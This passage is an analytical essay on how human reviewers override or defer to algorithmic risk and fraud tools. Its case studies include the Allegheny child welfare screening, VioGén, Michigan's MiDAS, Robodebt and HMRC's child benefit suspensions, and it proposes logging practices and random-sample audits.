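Withholding a tool can be simple. Dane County only had to leave a printed assessment out of half the hearings. Learning whether the decisions were right took far longer. The last random assignments were in December 2019, and the final report is dated January 2024. Without waiting for that report, the county planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020.

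## What the records of deployed systems show about overrides

An agency that never runs a trial may still have a log of what its tool recommended and what the official decided. The override rate is the easiest number to calculate from that log, but very different offices can have the same rate. In each row of this hypothetical table, reviewers change 10 of 1,000 outputs, or 1 percent.

| Office | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Final errors |
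|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent tool, alert reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, reviewers who catch only the obvious | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor tool, reviewers who override almost at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

Reviewers can't correct more mistakes than the number of outputs they change, so the share of a tool's mistakes they catch is at most the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If they change 1 percent of outputs and the tool is wrong on 10 percent, they catch at most a tenth of its mistakes. If the tool is wrong on only 1 percent, they may be catching all of them. An agency can't tell which case applies unless it knows its tool's error rate.

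### Polish job centers and Spanish police

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into profiles. According to GISWatch, clerks interviewed each person, the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the result determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in some early statistics, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles.

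AlgorithmWatch found that most clerks lacked the time to consider the decision in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The labor ministry had presented the tool as advisory but also wanted job centers to decide more uniformly, so it had some reason to welcome a low override rate. The low rate is therefore more likely to reflect a lack of real review than an excellent tool, but the override statistics can't settle this because they don't include how many profiles were wrong. A wrong profile is also hard to define. A clerk could have noticed a mistyped answer, but if the points system underrated someone's chances of finding work, only that person's later history could have revealed it, and the help they received would have affected that history.

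Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. The software adds up weighted answers to a set of questions. The resulting risk level determines how police protect the woman, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button.

Spanish police reportedly keep the risk level assigned by the VioGén software 95 percent of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes this figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same rate, but The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the Eticas report relied on limited data. Spanish officials again gave a figure of about 95 percent in a New York Times story, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm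 told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have stayed the same for ten years, or people may have kept repeating an old figure.

AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both describe the officers' discretion as a power to raise the risk level. If officers only raise it, the 5 percent of cases in which they changed the level don't show whether they notice risk levels that are too high. If the software underrated the danger in 20 percent of all cases, officers corrected at most a quarter of those mistakes, because they changed the level in only 5 percent.

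About 8 percent of women whom the software rated at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those it rated at low risk, have reported further harm, according to The Star. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. A low rating therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but these figures don't measure the tool's error rate. A low-risk forecast can be sound even if harm follows, and women with higher ratings received more protection, which may have prevented some attacks. Eticas found that 45 percent of all cases received the lowest rating, so many of the women killed would have had low ratings even if the software had assigned ratings at random.

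To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know whether the files of those 55 women contained evidence of danger that an officer could have acted on. Outsiders have had difficulty getting access to this kind of information. Eticas (2024) reports that it offered to do an internal audit, which never happened, so in 2021 it began an external audit with a foundation that works with survivors. The Markup reports that the published research on VioGén is fairly positive, but that critics object because the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

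Neither country's rate accounts for what officials would have decided on their own. The Dane County judge's decisions matched 70 percent of the recommendations she hadn't seen, so even a high rate of agreement may involve little deference.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a better test possible. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, while the most serious allegations go to investigators automatically. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown the workers a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. The tool's first version used one model to predict whether someone would report the child again and another to predict whether the county would remove the child from home. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in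 the family. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory," and a worker could drop it only with a supervisor's approval.

For more than a year, some of these scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for facts in the county's records. A family with a long history could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, and the county told researchers about the fault.

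*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores that correct data would have produced. It covered 11,802 referrals, the county's term for these reports, in which workers could choose whether to investigate. If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

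| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to get one whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale.

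De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the results mainly to what else the workers knew. Workers had the call itself and could open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and the researchers leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores or list the facts behind them. A list might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could not test any of these explanations because they had only the records of what happened.

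A "wrong" score in this study is one that the software calculated from faulty data. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, but the study did not measure whether workers notice that. Missing history is probably easier to spot than that kind of error, at least for someone who has the records open. If the tool had read the care home aide's earnings as zero and her pay stubs were in the file, an adjudicator could catch a similar fault in her claim.

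The flagged cases don't provide a detection rate either. The county dropped 43 percent of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake and 34 percent of all flagged cases. The closeness of these rates doesn't show that staff could hardly tell mistaken flags from correct ones, because a correct flag means only that the software used the right data, not that the family needed an investigation. Without a reference decision for each family, nobody can say how many cases the county was wrong to drop.

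Two years later, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that other facts about a case partly predicted the size of the error in its score. The families with wrong scores were therefore not a random selection, and workers may have treated them differently because their situations were different.

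The follow-up adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the screen had shown too low a number than when it had shown the right one. Nothing on the screen could have led workers to investigate these cases more often. The investigated families in this group were also more likely to have a case opened or reopened, which suggests that the callers or the records had given workers good reason for concern. Workers could have acted on that information without noticing that the score was wrong.

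Mistaken flags were more of a problem. In 2020 the researchers found that workers investigated these cases less often than flagged cases overall. In 2022 they found that workers investigated them more often than similar cases without a flag. Both can be true if staff resisted some mistaken flags but followed others. The later paper had only 41 such cases, and the increase fell short of its strict standard for statistical significance, so this is only a hint of automation bias. An agency that compared mistaken flags only with correct ones would see its staff resisting errors, but would miss the cases in which staff wrongly followed the flag.

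### Did overrides make decisions fairer?

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the county's records to estimate what would have happened if, instead of relying on workers' decisions, the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. It would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

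Workers departed from the score in both directions. For 22.3 percent of all Black children, they decided against an investigation that the hypothetical policy would have required, and for about 13 percent they opened one that it would not have required. The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members, who said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plainer account of the study, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

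In April 2022, just before the researchers presented their paper at a conference, the county told them that their data had problems, including errors in children's ID numbers, and sent them a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The main finding held, with the gap at 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for workers with the tool.

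The finding about accuracy did not hold up. The researchers had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county later removed the child from home or someone soon reported the child again. By that measure, the original data showed the tool alone to be 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it. In the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The measure was also weak, because an investigation can affect whether the county removes a child. There is good evidence that overrides narrowed the racial gap, but not that they were correct. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a difference in investigation rates can be justified if children in one group face greater risk.

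The study also became part of a public argument. An Associated Press story, available from the Pulitzer Center, reported that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, and that workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. Allegheny County objected to several points in the story, and its page about the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also lists a response in which the university researchers correct the story's account of their work.

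A more substantial challenge came in July 2026 from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the last two of whom helped develop the tool. Their paper, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use it without people. The paper instead compares decisions before and after the tool arrived, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. It finds that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 3.3 points, from about 11. The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The method assumes that investigation rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool.

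The disagreement is mostly about which baseline to use. Three analyses compare the share of Black children investigated with the share of other or white children investigated, but they used different data and methods.

| Analysis | People before the tool | Tool alone, hypothetical | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 15 points | 9 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
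| Rittenhouse and colleagues | About 11 points | Not the paper's question | 3.3 points smaller than before |

The tool alone would have produced the widest gap, which supports Cheng and colleagues. Adding the tool to the workers' decisions left the gap about the same or narrowed it, which supports Rittenhouse and colleagues. For an agency that plans to keep its staff, comparing the new process with the old one is more useful. The tool-alone result becomes relevant if a budget cut or a rising caseload leaves reviewers with so little time that they start approving whatever the tool recommends.

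*Better Together* (2025) reports a randomized experiment that supports the idea that a score can make child protection workers' decisions more equal. In cases where workers could see the score, racial differences in investigations fell among children with low scores. The paper suggests that the score may have led workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4 percent of the children in that agency's caseload were Black, so the result may not apply to a place like Allegheny County.

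### Judges who override toward detention

Green treats Allegheny County as an exception, and much of his evidence about overrides comes from courts. He cites studies by Stevenson, by Stevenson and Doleac, and by others in which US judges often detained defendants despite a recommendation to release them. In several of these studies, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Supporters had expected such scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that later studies found a smaller reduction or none, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

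According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. It also found that judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often. This second pattern can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats all the defendants in their own court alike.

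Suppose the tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants in each of two counties. In the first county, 900 of them are white and 100 are Black, and judges follow 90 percent of the recommendations for each group. In the second, 300 are white and 700 are Black, and judges follow 60 percent for each group. Across both counties, judges release 82.5 percent of the white defendants but only 63.8 percent of the Black defendants, although the judges in each county treat both groups alike. An agency with several offices could have the same problem, and a single override rate for the whole agency would not show it.

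Green concludes that judges typically override in harmful ways. The evidence that overrides differ by race is stronger than the evidence that individual overrides were wrong. Court records can't show whether a particular detention was a mistake, because of the selective labels problem. But if defendants with the same score fare differently by race, the difference is hard to explain away unless what judges know about them also differs by race.

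Judges may also be selective about which errors they accept. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Maryland courts by Bushway and colleagues, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offense was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. A court that tested its judges only with recommendations that were too high would have overestimated how well they catch errors.

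Several differences could explain why overrides narrowed the racial gap in Allegheny County and widened it in Kentucky. All the Allegheny workers were in one office, so differences between counties could not add to the gap. The office could also carry out only so many investigations. A worker who added a family against the tool's advice used up capacity that another family might need, whereas a judge who detains one more defendant may not feel such a limit. The studies did not test this explanation, but they show that an agency can't assume its overrides will resemble those in either place.

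### When agreeing is the easier choice

Cheng and colleagues report that in Allegheny County, investigation was the default for cases with a mandatory flag, and supervisors could drop a flagged case only if they documented and reviewed their reasons. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool was introduced, the share of cases investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among those with scores high enough for a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest. The default apparently changed decisions more than the score did. In Fogliato and colleagues' main analysis, the score had no clear additional effect once the flag was accounted for, although other checks suggested that it had some influence at the high end.

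This may have been an improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default usually applied, and that the county missed fewer children whom it later had to remove from home. But a default also makes people more likely to follow the tool when it is wrong, as the 41 mistaken flags suggest.

In Poland, the pressure was informal. Clerks expected no trouble if they accepted the profile but might have to defend a refusal to a supervisor. Whether the pressure is formal or informal, the override rate partly measures the effort or risk of disagreeing with the tool. An agency that demands written reasons only for overrides therefore shouldn't cite a low rate as evidence that its tool is good.

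Agencies have a legitimate reason to ask for explanations, since careless or biased overrides can harm people too. But if an agency asks only the reviewers who disagree with the tool, it learns nothing about why the others agreed. To avoid slowing down every case, it could ask for a short reason in a random sample of agreements as well as overrides. For the aide's claim, the adjudicator might have to name the document that supports a denial, whether or not the tool recommended denial.

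### Records that make overrides interpretable

An override rate depends on what an agency counts. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny County dropped 34 percent of the cases that its tool displayed as mandatory, while Cheng and colleagues found an override rate of 21 percent. The first study used the flags that workers saw and ended in December 2017. The second counted children, used corrected scores and continued into 2018. If an agency published either number without its definition, readers could be misled when comparing it with the other.

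To interpret its overrides, an agency would need to keep the following for each case:

- **The output as the reviewer saw it,** with the time, the version of the software and the data it used. Nobody could reproduce the Allegheny fault afterwards, so the researchers could study its effects only because the county had kept the displayed scores.
- **Whether the reviewer had a choice.** Some Allegheny investigations were automatic, and counting them as agreement would make workers seem more deferential than they were.
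- **The direction of any change.** Raising a woman's risk level in Spain and lowering it have very different consequences.
- **The reviewer, their office and their experience.** *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) uses records of this kind to study how experience relates to agreement with the score. Kentucky's results show why the office matters.
- **The time spent and the documents opened.** Neither proves that a reviewer thought about the case, but an adjudicator who approved a denial in 20 seconds without opening the aide's letter can't have weighed it.
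- **What happened later,** including appeals and their results.

An ordinary log also doesn't show when people change their minds to agree with the tool. Suppose the adjudicator reads the aide's file and decides to pay her, then sees "deny, voluntary quit" and denies the claim. The log records an agreement, although the tool changed the decision. Cheng and colleagues report that in Allegheny County, the caseworker made a recommendation before running the tool and passing the case to a supervisor. An agency with a similar procedure could store that first recommendation and compare it with the final decision. To limit the extra work, it might ask for a first decision only in a random sample of cases. This comparison would not replace a hold-out, because people may decide differently when they know they will see the tool's answer afterward.

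These records don't show which outputs were correct. To find out, the agency has to send a random sample of cases, including outputs that reviewers accepted, to a blind panel. The sample can be fairly small if the agency only wants to know whether a low override rate reflects an excellent tool or reviewers who aren't really checking. Suppose reviewers override 1 percent of outputs, and a panel judges 300 of those they accepted. If it finds no errors, the agency can be fairly confident that no more than about 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. If it finds 30, about a tenth of accepted outputs are wrong, and reviewers are catching at most about 9 percent of the tool's mistakes.

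## What investigations of failed systems found about the human role

An agency that never sends a random sample of cases to a panel may first learn that a tool is faulty from a lawyer, a journalist or jammed phone lines. By then, thousands of people may have lost money. Investigators can question staff and read internal documents, so they often learn more about what reviewers did than they could from a log of overrides. For each failure, it helps to ask what the tool did, where in the process people were involved, why they didn't stop the errors, and whether and how soon a panel deciding a random sample of cases would have exposed the fault.

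### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated system, in October 2013. It compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Fraud required an intention to mislead, which MiDAS could not determine, according to the federal district court's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich.). The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, due in 10 days if she had chosen electronic notices and 14 if she used paper. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS classified her case as fraud. Some answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could collect from her tax refunds and wages.

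Many of the discrepancies came from bad arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system spread each total evenly over the weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in an earlier ruling. If the care home aide earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then stopped working and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, the system would assign her $500 for each of the 13 weeks. She would seem to have hidden $500 in each week she didn't work.

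Published figures for the number of people accused conflict because they count different things. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. In a 2016 review, the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). That review is the source of the 93 percent error rate, and probably of the "more than 20,000" false accusations that Magesh and colleagues report. The agency later reviewed the remaining cases.

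| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The August figures, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are the most complete. The agency had alleged fraud against 49,910 people, some of them more than once. It reversed about 44,000, or 70 percent, of the nearly 63,000 findings that nobody had appealed. The 93 percent error rate that Ho and colleagues give for nearly 40,000 accused applicants comes from the first review, which covered a much smaller group.

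A reversal also didn't mean the agency had owed the claimant the money. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 93 and 85 percent are error rates for fraud accusations, so they aren't comparable with error rates for benefit denials.

### Why Michigan's staff didn't stop the errors

The cases were not assigned at random, so the difference between 85 and 44 percent does not show that investigators removed about half of the errors. The cases that reached an investigator may have contained stronger evidence or involved more claimants who had answered the questionnaire.

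The 44 percent is easier to explain. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same "logic trees" as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't respond. In the May 2017 review of cases with staff involvement, 72 percent of the reversals were due to spreading wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The federal labor department had since disallowed the practice. An attentive employee who followed the agency's rules would have made the same mistake as MiDAS. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so more fact-finding at the start might have prevented some false accusations.

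"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. An examiner reviewed the file of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, and opened a fraud investigation in May 2014. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she said she never saw. A year later, because she hadn't replied, it found that she had committed fraud. The bill was $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. In another plaintiff's case, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. But they were logged as "batch," the label for an automatic step, and the system had recorded the changes within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

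A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let the software only recommend a decision and have an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This review might have helped claimants, but the approval requirement would have made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

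A random sample could have exposed the problem by early 2014. MiDAS made an average of about 1,800 fraud findings a month without staff involvement. If investigators had picked 30 of them at random in the first weeks, phoned the claimants and asked employers for weekly wages, they would have found about 25 false accusations at an error rate of 85 percent. The agency kept making automatic findings until August 2015.

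This test would have worked only if the investigators could ask whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. If the agency had given them its logic trees, their answers would mostly have matched the software's, and MiDAS would have looked accurate.

Appeals were a weaker warning. Only 4,955 of the roughly 68,000 fraud cases went to a judge on appeal. The agency's total backlog of appeals grew to more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But a backlog can grow for many reasons, and its size doesn't show which rule is wrong.

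Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. It also agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants from whom it had wrongly collected money, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The ban puts a person back into the process, but it would not by itself stop an agency from giving that person a flawed logic tree to follow.

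### Robodebt and the removal of manual checks

Australia's welfare agency made much the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. Its debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019, according to Services Australia. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, it could raise a debt automatically. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

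Before Robodebt, the agency also used tax records, but a discrepancy only prompted a compliance officer to look at the file, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the agency largely dropped this review and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Staff still had some role, since Services Australia's list of the scheme's versions includes one with "Manual Intervention" in its name.

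A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, described Robodebt's automation as a set of business rules that could only perform defined actions on the data they received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission wanted future systems designed with "human agency" at their center. In response, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services."

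Restoring the officers would have helped people whose payslips showed that they had reported their income correctly, but it would not have solved the legal problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. An officer instructed to accept the average would have raised the same unlawful debt.

Some people did recognize the fault. The department responsible for social security policy repeatedly warned in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging. Once the scheme was running, tribunal members could cancel individual debts but could not shut off the software. They rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued, according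 to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The 2015 pilot would have been a good time for a hold-out. Officers could have taken a few hundred discrepancies at random, obtained payslips, and worked out each debt from what the person had earned in each fortnight. This would probably have taken a few months, mostly spent waiting for documents, and could have been finished before the online version began in September 2016. The results would have shown how often averaging created a false debt and how large the errors were.

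Officials might not have acted on those results, since they had already gone ahead despite a warning that the method might be unlawful. A benchmark is most useful to an agency that doesn't know its tool is faulty. For a benchmark to work in Australia, a body outside the department would have needed the power to see the results and stop the scheme.

### Selected files in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration used a model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a family. They therefore couldn't judge whether the selection was justified.

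The model was only part of the problem. Parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance, and the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019 that the law required this. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A random sample could have exposed only one of these two faults. Officials could have examined randomly chosen families together with those the model selected, without knowing which were which. Within months, the administration might have learned whether the model found more real irregularities than random selection would, and whether it singled out foreign citizens without good reason. The sample would not have revealed the harsh repayment rule as an error, because officials would have applied the rule to both groups and a panel that followed the court's rulings would have approved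 the results.

### Britain's missing payroll check

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but many don't report the move, so HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants with airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have left for a long time. Both departments knew this was weak evidence of where someone lived. The data included people who had booked a flight and then canceled, and didn't show when people who had flown out returned by ferry or train.

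HMRC tested the idea properly, at least at first. In 2024 it sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Before HMRC contacted anyone the data had flagged, experienced staff checked its payroll records for signs that they still worked in the UK. If staff found any, the family kept its benefit and never heard about the inquiry. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 flagged claimants and asked them for evidence.

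For the wider rollout in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. Checking payroll records takes judgment because, for example, a company director may stay on a UK payroll while living abroad. Managers thought the check too difficult for the new staff, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process, after it had suspended payments.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
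|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check | Before any suspension | After suspension |
| Cleared by payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Otherwise found eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making to suspend payments and that staff did so by hand, following guidance. Formally, then, HMRC had a human in the loop for every suspension. But the staff had no payroll evidence and, by late October, were opening more than 5,000 inquiries a week. Some flags made no sense even without that evidence, because the child had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

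At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the check with little oversight, and no senior official was responsible for the whole project. The government first said that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" the check and expected most of the suspensions to be correct (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*). But a Treasury minister later said in a written answer that HMRC had removed it "to streamline the process" (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*).

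Most of the suspensions turned out to be wrong. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that about 14,400 of the 23,700 families whose cases had closed by late July were eligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and come home through the Republic of Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

These totals are less exact than they look. HMRC says the share of ineligible families was smaller partly because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone once problems emerged, which may have allowed some ineligible people to keep their benefit. It also ends payments to families who don't reply, some of whom may be eligible. The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8 percent in December 2025 to 41 percent by February because ineligible cases took longer to close. An evaluation that stopped in December would have greatly understated how well the travel data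 identified ineligible families.

HMRC noticed the trouble in mid-October, about ten weeks after the rollout began, when calls from claimants rose. Complaints about child benefit had not increased. Journalists and members of parliament raised the problem at about the same time. Within two to four weeks, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore payments to 5,327 families.

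HMRC could have found the fault sooner. It opened only about 2,000 inquiries before it began to expand the exercise in mid-September. In August, with more than nine in ten of the suspensions still to come, it could have asked experienced staff to check 100 randomly chosen flagged claims using the pilot's procedure. Judging by the later results, they would have found evidence of a UK job in about 22. But a sample of this size would probably have missed the problem in Northern Ireland, because only three or four of the claims would have come from there.

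HMRC could have foreseen part of the damage without a new sample. In the pilot, the payroll check had cleared about one flagged family in eight, so suspending payments before the check was bound to hurt many eligible families. The pilot had tested the travel data together with experienced staff, but HMRC then introduced the data without them. An agency that replaces its reviewers or removes one of their sources of information has changed the system it tested, even if the software is the same. The data had changed too, because the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun.

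HMRC restarted the inquiries in March 2026, starting with 50 a week. It put the payroll check back at the beginning, gave families a month to reply before suspending anything, and had a separate team check the handling of every case. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible. But HMRC had opened almost 4,100 inquiries by then, and given what happened in the first rollout, there is reason to wait for the remaining cases to close before drawing conclusions.

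### The limits of learning from failures

Public inquiries can show how human reviewers fail but not how often, because no one holds an inquiry into a tool whose mistakes staff caught early. Suppose 1,000 agencies introduce faulty tools, and reviewers stop the damage in 950 of them. If investigators examine only the other 50, every investigation will find that human review failed, although it worked in 95 percent of the agencies.

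These investigations are also more likely to follow wrongly stopped payments than wrongly made ones. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, most of them from families whose child benefit had stopped. People whom a tool wrongly pays have little reason to call, so a system that misses a lot of fraud may never become a scandal through claimants' complaints.

The investigations offer especially little evidence about how attentive reviewers were. Michigan's staff worked from bad rules, Australia had removed most of its reviewers, and HMRC's temporary workers lacked the records they needed. None of the investigations measured what share of errors these people would have caught with lawful rules and full files. The failures suggest that an agency can make careful review useless before it begins, but they are poor evidence that officials simply approve whatever a computer produces.

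Agencies could correct some of this bias by recording the faults their staff catch early and letting researchers study them, much as Allegheny County did with its miscalculated risk scores.
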